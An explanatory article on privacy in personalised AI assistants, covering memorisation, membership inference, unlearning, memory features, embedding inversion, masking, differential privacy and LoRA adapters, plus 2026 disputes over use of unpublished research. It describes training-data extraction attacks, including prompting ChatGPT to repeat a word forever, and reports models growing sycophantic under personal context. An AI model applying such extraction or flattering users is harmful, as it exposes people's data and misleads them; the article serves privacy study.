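# Personalising AI assistants while keeping user data out of shared model weights

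## Why personal data in shared weights is hard to protect

Personalisation means adapting an AI assistant to how one person writes, what they usually ask for and which facts about them bear on a good answer. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. These are shared weights, because millions of people normally use the same set. To adapt to one person, the system also needs their user history, which is their past messages, documents or ratings. It uses this history to make a user state, which is whatever it stores in order to personalise. The user state can be text, a small set of extra parameters, a vector or a short code.

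A provider could train the shared weights on user conversations, and to some extent providers do. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI excludes enterprise customers' inputs and outputs by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Other designs adapt the assistant but keep each person's data out of the shared weights. The reasons for keeping it out lie in how a model produces text and how training changes the model.

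### Weights, prompt and activations

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its input is the prompt, which holds the provider's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the user has attached. The software turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by weights and combines information from different positions in the text. The intermediate results are the model's internal activations. From the last layer the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

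p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Personal information can enter this process at three places.

- Training can put it into the weights. The effect lasts until someone changes the weights again, and if the weights are shared it reaches every user.
- The system can write it into the prompt. The weights stay as they were, and the next person's request starts from a prompt without it. The provider may still keep a log.
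- The system can add a vector to the activations while the model is computing, which might push the answer towards short sentences, for example. This changes neither the text of the prompt nor the weights. Activations also carry personal information whenever the prompt does, because the model computes them from the prompt.

Ines, a hypothetical user, has epilepsy and has worked with the same assistant for a year. Her user history contains questions about a seizure drug, two letters to a neurologist and a complaint to an insurer. It also shows that she likes to write in short sentences, without small talk or exclamation marks. A good assistant would apply this style to nearly everything it writes for her but rarely bring in her epilepsy, perhaps when she asks whether a job with night shifts would suit her. She cares far more about keeping her epilepsy private than her writing style. But the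 two are hard to separate because drug names and clinical terms are part of how she writes.

### What happens when many people's data trains one model

During training, an algorithm takes a passage of text and measures how improbable the model found each token that actually came next. The sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the loss. The algorithm then works out in which direction to move every weight so that the loss falls, and moves them all a little. In the simplest version, after n such steps the weights are

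wₙ = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where w₀ is the starting point, η is the size of a step and each g is the adjustment that one batch of text called for. If Ines's messages are in the training data, they contributed to a few of the g terms. Other people's text contributed to the rest. No particular weight holds the fact that she has epilepsy, and no weight is free of her influence either.

Most of what a model learns in training is general, such as grammar or the usual form of a letter to an insurer, but some of it is specific. A model has memorised a passage when training has made that passage so probable that the model can reproduce it, sometimes word for word. Passages that occur many times in the training data are the most likely to be memorised, though a single occurrence can be enough.

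Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the data a model was trained on or given. The basic version measures the model's loss on a letter, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. An unusually low loss suggests that the letter may have been in the training set, but this is weak evidence because some letters are predictable to any model. Stronger attacks train several reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. The attacker needs a candidate text, so someone testing for Ines's letter to the neurologist already has the letter. A positive result can still reveal something new. If a provider had tuned a model on conversations from a clinic's patient service, membership would show that Ines was a patient there.

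Extraction goes further and recovers content that the attacker did not have. Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated about 600,000 samples of text from the model and ranked them with membership-inference measures, for instance by looking for text that GPT-2 predicted much better than a smaller model did. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were memorised training text. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses, and some appeared in only one training document.

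Memorised text can also be extracted from chat assistants, which, unlike GPT-2, are trained further after learning to predict text. Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of which exactly matched pages on the public web. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about 200 US dollars in usage fees. Chat training had stopped the model from producing such text in ordinary conversation, but the text could still be recovered from the weights.

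More recent work has found limits to the risk, at least from membership inference. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the reference-model attack, which takes a lot of compute, on models of up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than chance, but in realistic settings its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many verdicts on single records were so unstable that they were no better than a coin flip. An attacker who wants to know whether one letter was among billions of web pages will therefore often fail. A provider that tunes a model with several passes over a much smaller set of conversations has less reason to feel safe, because repetition drives memorisation. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the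 distribution of a result, can bound the risk during training, but it somewhat reduces the model's quality.

Given these findings, Ines's letters will probably never appear in the model's output. But neither she nor the provider can say in advance which passages might appear, and the provider would have to test the model to find out.

### Why removing one person afterwards is difficult

Suppose Ines asks the provider to delete her data. Deleting her history from a database is routine, but removing its effect on the weights is harder. Even if the provider had stored the adjustments that her messages caused, subtracting them from the sum in the formula above would not give the model that would have existed without her data. Every later adjustment started from weights that her messages had already changed, so those adjustments would have been different too.

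Retraining a model without a person's data is the only certain way to remove that data's influence. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this with less computation. The provider splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines their outputs. When someone leaves, the provider deletes their data and retrains only the model that was trained on it, starting from the last checkpoint before the data was used. However, each model sees only a fraction of the data and the provider has to maintain many models instead of one, which are serious drawbacks for large language models.

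The other route is approximate unlearning, which edits the finished weights until the person's influence appears to be gone. One technique runs training in reverse on the person's data, raising the loss where training had lowered it. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) survey such methods and note that in some configurations this one makes the model's general abilities collapse. Other techniques disturb the internal representations that a topic depends on, but they still modify the shared weights. Approximate methods in general lack a formal guarantee that the influence is gone. Schneider and colleagues give an example close to Ines's case, an assistant that has picked up a user's medical vocabulary through training. After a deletion request, membership inference could still reveal that the person's data was in the training set, and extraction could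 recover individual examples.

They describe removal without retraining as computationally infeasible, which somewhat overstates the difficulty providers face in practice. Providers train new models regularly and can leave Ines's data out of the next one. Until then the old weights remain in use, and if the provider has published them, copies remain on other people's machines for good. A system that never lets user data into the shared weights avoids this problem, because it can remove a person by deleting their user state.

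### Who could learn it

Whether a design protects Ines depends on whom she needs protection from. Four observers cover most of the cases.

- Other users send their own prompts to the same model and see its answers. If her messages helped train the shared weights, other users can attempt extraction. If her user state is separate, they should see nothing of it unless the software confuses two accounts.
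- The provider runs the servers. In an ordinary cloud service it can read the user history, the user state, the prompt and the activations, and it chooses what goes into the next round of training.
- Recipients of the assistant's output see the emails, posts and bookings that it produces on her behalf. Her manager might receive a message that moves a meeting and gives a neurology appointment as the reason.
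- A thief of the stored user state has copied whatever personalises the assistant for her, from a server, a laptop or a backup.

Keeping user state separate from the shared weights helps protect it from other users, but can make it easier to steal. An attacker needs to take only one directory, rather than extract one person's influence from weights that many people shaped. Schneider and colleagues raise this risk about their own design, and add that when the underlying model is openly available, the attacker could load the stolen user state into a local copy. They treat encryption and access controls as requirements for deployment.

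Researchers who call a method "privacy-preserving" often have only some of these observers in mind. In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani (2025) define a violation as the model revealing one user's confidential information to another. They therefore study methods that use only the person's own data, either by placing documents in the prompt or by training a small private set of parameters, and they count both as private. They object to earlier systems that trained a common pool of such parameters on many users' data, since information could pass between users that way.

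This is a workable rule for comparing methods, because it isolates the danger that shared training creates and an experimenter can satisfy it by construction. But a service may store every letter Ines has written, in readable form, on its own machines and still count as private. Under a stricter definition, the company that runs the assistant must also be unable to read her data, or at least unable to use it for other purposes. A policy or contract restricts what the company does with the data but doesn't remove its ability to read it, so Ines has to trust the company's account of what happens on its servers.

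### Two disputes over unpublished work

In September 2026, two groups of researchers were in that position. Each had put unpublished work into a company's AI tool, and that company then announced a closely related result from its own model.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year studying whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the same equations. Around 10,000 AI agents had found the solution using an unreleased model. Buckmaster had put all his project drafts into Codex, and before the announcement he asked OpenAI staff whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By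 his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, they told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was accusing no one.

OpenAI's position became firmer over two days. In its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release or had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to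 solve the problem. The following evening, OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, through training or otherwise, according to a statement reproduced by Smithsonian Magazine.

These answers concern two ways user data could reach the model. Searching a user's sessions while working on a proof would put the data in the prompt, and Chen's denial covers this. Training on de-identified sessions would put it in the weights, which the first announcement did not rule out. The later statement rules this out for two months, including the August breakthrough. For the earlier part of the collaboration, the company's published position is still that an influence is unlikely.

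Outsiders could examine the mathematics because OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. Comparing the proofs did not clearly show whether the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's. OpenAI called the proofs significantly different. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, by totally different means, but Scientific American reported that the full Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. Similarity could have other explanations, since Buckmaster credits the basic approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that it began the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two problems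 of this rank.

The training data, the Codex access logs and the de-identification procedure all stayed inside OpenAI, and outsiders could not try membership inference because the company had not released the model. Access to the model might not have helped much. Writing about the case, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks what companies mean when they use data to "improve model performance". He asks whether a secret key pasted into Codex could come back out in someone else's session, and whether his partial work on a prize problem could help a later model solve it for someone else. Extraction tests are relevant to the first question. But a model might become better at a type of argument without retaining a sentence of the drafts it trained on, and a person who sees only the model's answers has no reliable way to detect that.

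The second dispute concerned biology. On September 23 Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out an enzyme system whose layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre said in an interview carried by the Turkish newspaper Sabah that, beyond chat, extensions had given Claude access to parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on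 Slack.

Sabah's headline, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), refers to a "stolen" discovery, but Mestre was more cautious in the interview. He said the overlap extended to the same genes in the same viruses, but he could not say for certain whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished results. He also seriously questioned the label "autonomous".

*Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), from the news blog Bot Mutiny, reports Anthropic's reply that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. This denial is broader than OpenAI's first one because it covers training without a time limit. However, text that Claude reads from a connected drive enters the prompt, and it is unclear from the quoted phrase whether Anthropic counts such text as part of a transcript.

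Here too, outsiders could compare little beyond the findings. An independent search of viral DNA could well find the same genes. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many in the field knew about these systems. Confirming or refuting the suspicion would require inspecting Anthropic's training data and access records, and Bot Mutiny found no published evidence that resolved it.

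Mestre said he would stop using Claude altogether, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. He told Sabah that he wants AI companies to replace vague defaults with explicit consent, provide control, in a form researchers can audit, over which connected services an agent may open, and clearly separate the data a model receives while answering from the data that trains it.

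## Retrieval: keeping the user's history as text outside the model

Retrieval is the most direct way to get the separation Mestre asked for. The system keeps each user's history, or notes made from it, as ordinary text in a store tied to that user's account. When the user makes a request, software searches the store for relevant items and copies them into the prompt. The user state is therefore text that Ines could open, correct or delete.

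### From a request to a personalised answer

Salemi and Zamani write the procedure as

ŷ = M(φp(x, R(φq(x), k)))

which is easiest to follow from the inside outwards. The request is x. The function φq turns it into a search query, in their experiments by dropping the standard wording of the task and keeping the part that varies. The retriever R ranks the items in the user's store against that query and returns the best k of them. The function φp joins these items and the request into one prompt. M is the language model and ŷ is the answer it generates. Since M receives only text, a developer can use the method with a commercial model whose weights are inaccessible.

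Most of the difficulty lies in R. A long-established ranker, BM25, matches words. For a query q and a stored item d it computes

score(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(t, d)(a + 1) / (f(t, d) + a(1 − b + b|d|/L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the item, and IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rare words. |d| is the item's length, L is the average item length in the store, and the constants a and b control how much repetition and length affect the score. An item that shares no word with the query scores zero.

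Contriever is a neural network used to retrieve text by meaning. It converts each text into an embedding, a vector positioned so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The system embeds every stored item in advance and indexes the vectors. When a request arrives, it embeds the query and searches for the nearest vectors. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and an item's vector d, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The simplest ranker, recency, returns the newest items regardless of the query.

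Suppose Ines's store holds three notes, oldest first:

1. She likes short sentences and no exclamation marks.
2. She has epilepsy, and lack of sleep can bring on a seizure.
3. She has complained to her insurer about a rejected claim.

She asks whether a job with night shifts would suit her, and the system retrieves only one note (k = 1). BM25 scores every note zero because none contains "job", "night" or "shifts". Ranking by recency would retrieve the complaint. An embedding model might give the notes similarities of 0.08, 0.47 and 0.15, with the note about epilepsy scoring highest because night work and sleep are related subjects. φp then places that note above her question, so the model can warn her about lost sleep.

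The search did not retrieve the note about style, although it applies to every answer. Searching by subject will rarely find a preference that applies to all subjects, so it makes sense to include such preferences in every prompt. Setting k to 3 would have retrieved all three notes, but with a year of notes, a larger k adds more irrelevant and possibly sensitive text to the prompt and makes each request slower and more expensive.

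No single ranker is best for every task. Salemi and Zamani compared several on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised classification and writing tasks, giving an 11-billion-parameter model four items from the user's history per request. The model predicted which of two papers a researcher would cite slightly more accurately with Contriever than with BM25 (0.636 against 0.626), but it wrote better email subject lines with BM25. A selector trained to choose a ranker for each request gave the best retrieval results on six of the seven tasks.

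### Memory in current assistants

As of the end of 2026, the memory features of the leading assistants combine saved facts, summaries and search over old conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the software added to this list only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip, and let entries go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reviews many past conversations and writes up what seems useful. The 2026 version builds on this process and also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

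ChatGPT can draw personal context from old chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for this context when it is likely to improve the response, rather than for every request. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details the assistant can still use.

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Claude used to summarise a user's conversations once a day, but since a redesign in 2026 it has saved notes during conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these notes as short files, sorted by topic, that the user can edit one at a time. On paid plans Claude can also search old conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches use retrieval and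 appear on screen as they happen. Search needs text that the servers can read, so it is unavailable to organisations that encrypt their conversations with their own keys.

Gemini uses a person's saved chats to generate "personalised insights" (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026), and some users can view and edit a memory summary.

The companies treat a fact like Ines's epilepsy differently. Claude does not save health topics unless she turns on a setting for sensitive subjects, and it never saves some items, such as government ID numbers, even on request. Gemini may use sensitive information from her chats whenever its Memory setting is on. Anthropic's default protects her privacy better, but Claude might then answer the question about night shifts without considering her epilepsy, the most important fact.

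### Memory and training are separate settings

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), Loomba and Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, describe memory as an assistant rereading stored notes. The conversations behind those notes can still be used separately to train a later model. According to Microsoft, users of its Copilot app before an August 2026 update could opt out of training and keep personalisation on.

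Personal ChatGPT accounts have a training setting called "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models, so the information stored to personalise the assistant can also become training data.

Users of Anthropic's consumer products choose whether to allow training on their chats. *Is my data used for model training?* says that if they allow it, the company may use the entire conversation. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. The policy excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. This partly answers the question the Copenhagen dispute left open about files Claude reads from a connected drive. But if Claude summarises such a file in an answer, the summary is presumably part of the conversation.

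Google has separate Memory and Keep activity settings, but they depend on the same data. Gemini's memory of past chats draws on saved activity, which Google also uses to train its models. With Keep activity off, new chats do not enter saved activity, so they presumably cannot feed this memory either. Even then, Google says that a user's Gemini settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. OpenAI's remark about "de-identified data" in the Navier–Stokes dispute left a similar gap.

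If Ines turns memory off but leaves training on, she gets impersonal answers while her letters may still help to train the next model. She needs memory on and training off. Opting out also affects only future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that her data will remain in models already trained and in training already started.

### What the provider and a thief can read

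With training off, retrieval protects Ines well from other users, because the assistant doesn't search her store when it answers them. If it copies anything from her notes into a message or a web search, the recipient may still learn it.

The provider can read the retrieved notes in the prompt, and usually the whole store. If Ines kept the store on her laptop, the provider would see only the notes retrieved for each request, but a question about her health would retrieve the sensitive ones. Encrypting the stored notes, as Anthropic does, helps protect them from someone who steals a disk, but the servers still have to decrypt a note before the model can use it. The provider may also use the store for advertising. In the updated Copilot app, Microsoft may use saved memories to personalise advertisements unless the user turns this off. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements.

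A thief who copies the store can read the user's history. If the store holds only embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the text, attackers can often reconstruct some of the text from them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes a 2023 attack that recovered substantial portions of the original text, including from embeddings made by a commercial OpenAI model. One network generates a candidate text from the stolen embedding. The attacker embeds the candidate and compares the result with the stolen embedding, and a second network uses the difference to correct the text. Repeating this brings the text closer to the original. A company that keeps only embeddings to reduce the personal data it holds may therefore still be holding recoverable text.

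All the reconstruction attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Access can be easy to get, because companies sell embeddings through public interfaces. Zero2Text, a 2026 attack, needs no leaked pairs or advance training. A language model generates candidate sentences, the attacker submits them to the victim's embedding model, and the attacker uses the results to fit a regression that translates between their own embeddings and the victim's. According to the survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), attackers can also combine clues from several vectors retrieved for one question.

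Simple defences do not help much. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) considers a scheme that multiplies every embedding e by a secret positive number c. An attacker can remove c by dividing each vector by its length, since ce/|ce| = e/|e|. Adding random noise removes information, but the retriever needs the same information to rank the notes. Recovering text from embeddings matters most when they are stored separately from the text or kept after it is deleted, because a thief who has the text does not need the embeddings.

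For the same reason, deleting the note about epilepsy means removing its text, its embedding, every summary that mentions it and eventually the copies in backups. OpenAI, for example, tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option does not delete the source.

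Deleting a conversation in Claude does not delete the notes made from it. In Claude's older design, the daily summary dropped deleted conversations automatically. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes it.

Removing a person's data from stored text is much easier than removing it from trained weights. Loomba and Leong point out that saved memories may resemble a conventional database of personal information, which is subject to duties of access, correction and deletion. Under Californian law, these duties can cover what the system inferred as well as what the user said. Their example is a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend. The system might wrongly conclude that the user no longer has the allergy, and this would affect later recommendations until someone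 found the mistake.

### Masking sensitive terms

One way to hide information from the provider is to replace sensitive terms before the prompt leaves a machine the user trusts. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs*, fine-tuned small models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for this. The local model reads the request and the retrieved documents and writes a table of substitutes, replacing New Zealand with Australia, for example, and 4.2% with 5%. Software applies the table throughout the prompt, sends the result to the external model, and then reverses the substitutions in the answer.

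The test used 600 questions about 300 documents, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the external models. Without masking, these models answered more than 99% of the questions correctly. The best combination, Llama 3.2 for masking and Claude for answering, hid the information needed for the answer in 89.67% of cases. In 83.67% of cases, it both hid the information and gave the user the right answer.

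The fall from 99% to 84% overstates the loss of quality, because the lower figure also counts every failure to hide something as an error. The difference between 89.67% and 83.67% is more informative, because it shows that about 7% of the answers were wrong or could not be restored when masking worked.

Masking was less reliable across whole documents. The best model correctly replaced 77.83% of the sensitive terms. A typical 300-word document has about 15 such terms, so about three would be left exposed or badly replaced. The researchers did not test whether a provider could guess the original terms from the surrounding text.

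For Ines, masking would work well for the names of her neurologist and insurer, but badly for the question about night shifts. If the local model replaced "epilepsy" with another illness, the external model would give advice about the wrong illness, and restoring the word afterwards would make that advice appear to apply to her. Almohaimeed and colleagues mostly tested questions whose answers the model could look up in a document, and none of their six subject areas was medical.

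### Differentially private retrieval

Another approach limits how much any one stored document can affect an answer. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, introduced an early version for collections in which each document comes from a different person. Let D and D′ be two collections that differ in one person's document. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

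Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The system retrieves up to 50 documents and gives each to a separate copy of the model. Each copy votes for the next token, so one document can change at most one vote, and the system adds noise to the count before choosing a winner. Each noisy vote uses part of a fixed privacy budget, ε, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. A long answer would soon use up the budget, so the system first checks whether enough copies agree with a model given no documents. If they do, it uses that model's token and none of the budget.

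Koga and colleagues found that the method mostly beat a model without retrieval once ε reached about 10. With a small model on trivia questions, accuracy under the best settings was 48% at ε = 5, 57% at ε = 10 and 61% at ε = 40. An ε of 10 is a weak formal guarantee, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The guarantee also covers only one question, and further questions about the same documents weaken it. Even so, a membership inference attack on a store of medical conversations did no better than chance at ε = 10.

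The trivia results also depend on having many relevant documents. The researchers left out questions with fewer than 20, because replacing one document would then change the answer too much. Almohaimeed and colleagues summarise follow-up methods from 2025 and 2026 that give the model a privacy-protected list of important concepts from the documents instead of the documents.

The 2024 method suits a clinic answering patients' questions from many other patients' records, but not Ines's private store, where a single note about epilepsy should change the answer. It also does not protect her from the provider, because the copies of the model process the documents in full.

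### Unwanted effects of personal context

Even a perfectly private store of user history can make answers worse. In August 2026, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reported tests of 13 models with and without user profiles and retrieved memories. Personal context consistently made three problems worse: models mentioned personal information unnecessarily, narrowed their answers towards the user's existing preferences, and agreed too readily with the user's opinions (sycophancy). Scores fell by an average of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% respectively. The researchers designed their tests to bring out these problems, so the percentages do not show how often the problems occur in ordinary use.

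Irrelevant personalisation could lead the assistant to mention Ines's epilepsy in an answer about a recipe. Sycophancy would do more harm when she asks whether her complaint to the insurer is justified, because the store contains only her side of the argument.

Better retrieval would prevent some of this, for example by returning no notes when none is close enough to the request. It would not prevent sycophancy, because the complaint is relevant to her question. Providers also need to test whether the assistant refrains from using notes when it should. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. Following preferences includes obeying a request not to raise a subject again, but that helps only after the user has noticed the problem and complained.

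## Per-user adapters: a small private set of weights for each person

Ines likes short sentences in nearly everything the assistant writes for her. A search by subject rarely finds a preference like that, but training can build it into the model. To keep her data out of the shared weights, the system leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, on her user history. The adapter is her user state, and the software applies it only to her requests.

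### How LoRA changes a model

The usual kind of personal adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each layer of a language model multiplies an input vector x by several weight matrices. Ordinary training can change every number in such a matrix, W₀. LoRA keeps W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the software can add it to W₀. Developers keep r, the rank, small.

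*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a width of 4096 and a rank of 8 as typical values. A 4096 by 4096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each contain 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the full matrix.

The low rank limits what the adapter can do. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The layer's output becomes W₀x + b(a·x). The product a·x measures how far the input points in one direction, and the adapter adds b in proportion. Rank 8 allows eight such adjustments in each matrix. A higher rank can express a more complicated change but takes more storage.

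Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. The algorithm then lowers the loss as in ordinary training, but changes only A and B. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for the two matrices are

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ

These have the same small shapes as B and A. The algorithm never computes or stores a gradient for W₀, which saves a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method and reports that it can train GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, with 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory.

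### Turning a history into training examples

Training needs inputs paired with the outputs the model should learn to produce. Some user histories already contain these pairs. In LaMP, a reviewer's history pairs each review with a star rating, and an email user's history pairs each message with its subject line. When a history contains only text, Salemi and Zamani give the model the first 10–20% of a text and train it to produce the rest.

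Training would split one of Ines's letters to her neurologist into an opening and a continuation. To lower the loss on the continuation, it makes both her short sentences and the name of her drug more probable, because it has no step that separates her style from her illness. She could leave the medical letters out, but the adapter would then learn less about how she writes to doctors. She also can't open the finished adapter and correct one fact, as she could with a stored note.

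### One adapter per user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Tan, Zeng and colleagues proposed a separate adapter for each person. They called the design One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

OPPU has two stages. Tan and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on many users' data to do the LaMP tasks, and merged the result into its weights. They then froze this model and trained a personal adapter for each of 100 other people, chosen because they had the longest histories.

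In the first stage, OPPU trains the shared weights on data from source users. In the second, it personalises the system for 100 target users, whose data stays out of the shared weights. A service could recruit volunteers as source users, but their data would face the same extraction and membership inference risks as in any shared training.

The adapters clearly helped with movie tagging, where the model chooses a tag such as "dark comedy" for a film. Accuracy was 47.8% without personalisation, 58.7% with one retrieved item from the person's history, 60.0% with the adapter alone and 62.6% with both. The adapter helped less when four items were retrieved, raising accuracy from 62.2% to 64.5%.

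Tan and colleagues also tested what happens when a person's history has little to do with the request, by keeping only the 100 least similar items for each person. On a task of identifying which paper a researcher cited, the model without personalisation scored 65.9%. Retrieving one item lowered the score to 62.6%, while an adapter trained on the 100 items raised it to 68.3%. This fits the idea that an adapter learns general habits, whereas retrieval depends on finding a relevant example. However, the task had only 123 questions, so the adapter answered only about three more correctly than the unpersonalised model.

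Each person in these tests did one kind of task. An assistant's adapter would have to learn from letters, recipes and insurance complaints all at once, which is probably harder.

### Running many adapters on one server

After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ permanently. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but it suits only one person. A service with many users keeps the adapters separate, so that for user i the layer computes

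W₀xᵢ + BᵢAᵢxᵢ

The first term uses the same matrix for everyone, so the server can collect requests from many people, compute W₀x for all of them together and then add each person's small correction. It needs only one copy of the large model in GPU memory.

Calculating the corrections one user at a time would waste much of this advantage. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a GPU routine that handles different adapters in one batch. The Punica system processed 12 times as much text as the serving systems of the time and added only 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from one machine. According to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), the S-LoRA system manages adapters and the model's working memory for each conversation in one shared pool.

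If Ines has not used the assistant for a while, her adapter may need to be loaded from slower storage. The review describes another system, CaraServe, that starts processing the prompt on the CPU while the GPU loads the adapter. *Loquetier* (2025) combines serving with training, so a provider could update some people's adapters on the machines that answer other people's requests. Punica's original routine was unsuitable for this because it required every layer to have the same adapter configuration.

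Storage is manageable but not trivial. Salemi and Zamani estimate 55 MB for a rank-8 adapter on FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, against 45 GB for a full copy of the model. They adapt 216 matrices of 4096 by 4096, which at rank 8 takes about 14 million numbers of four bytes each. A million users would need 55 TB for adapters or 45,000 TB for full models. With larger adapters of 200 MB each, 100 million users would need 20,000 TB. Text notes take up far less space, which is one reason some later designs assemble adapters from parts trained on other people.

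### Adapters compared with retrieval

Salemi and Zamani tested adapters and retrieval, separately and together, on all seven LaMP tasks. They used FlanT5-XXL without first training it on the tasks. For each test user, they trained adapters at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 on the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Each training run went through the user's history 50 times. The retrieval tests again used four items per request. They trained 37,560 adapters, and the work took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

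On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07% and the combination by 15.98%. The table gives one measure per task, using the best rank for the adapters and the best overall retriever. The writing tasks use ROUGE-1, which counts the words that the model's text shares with what the person wrote.

| Task and measure | No personalisation | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
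|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
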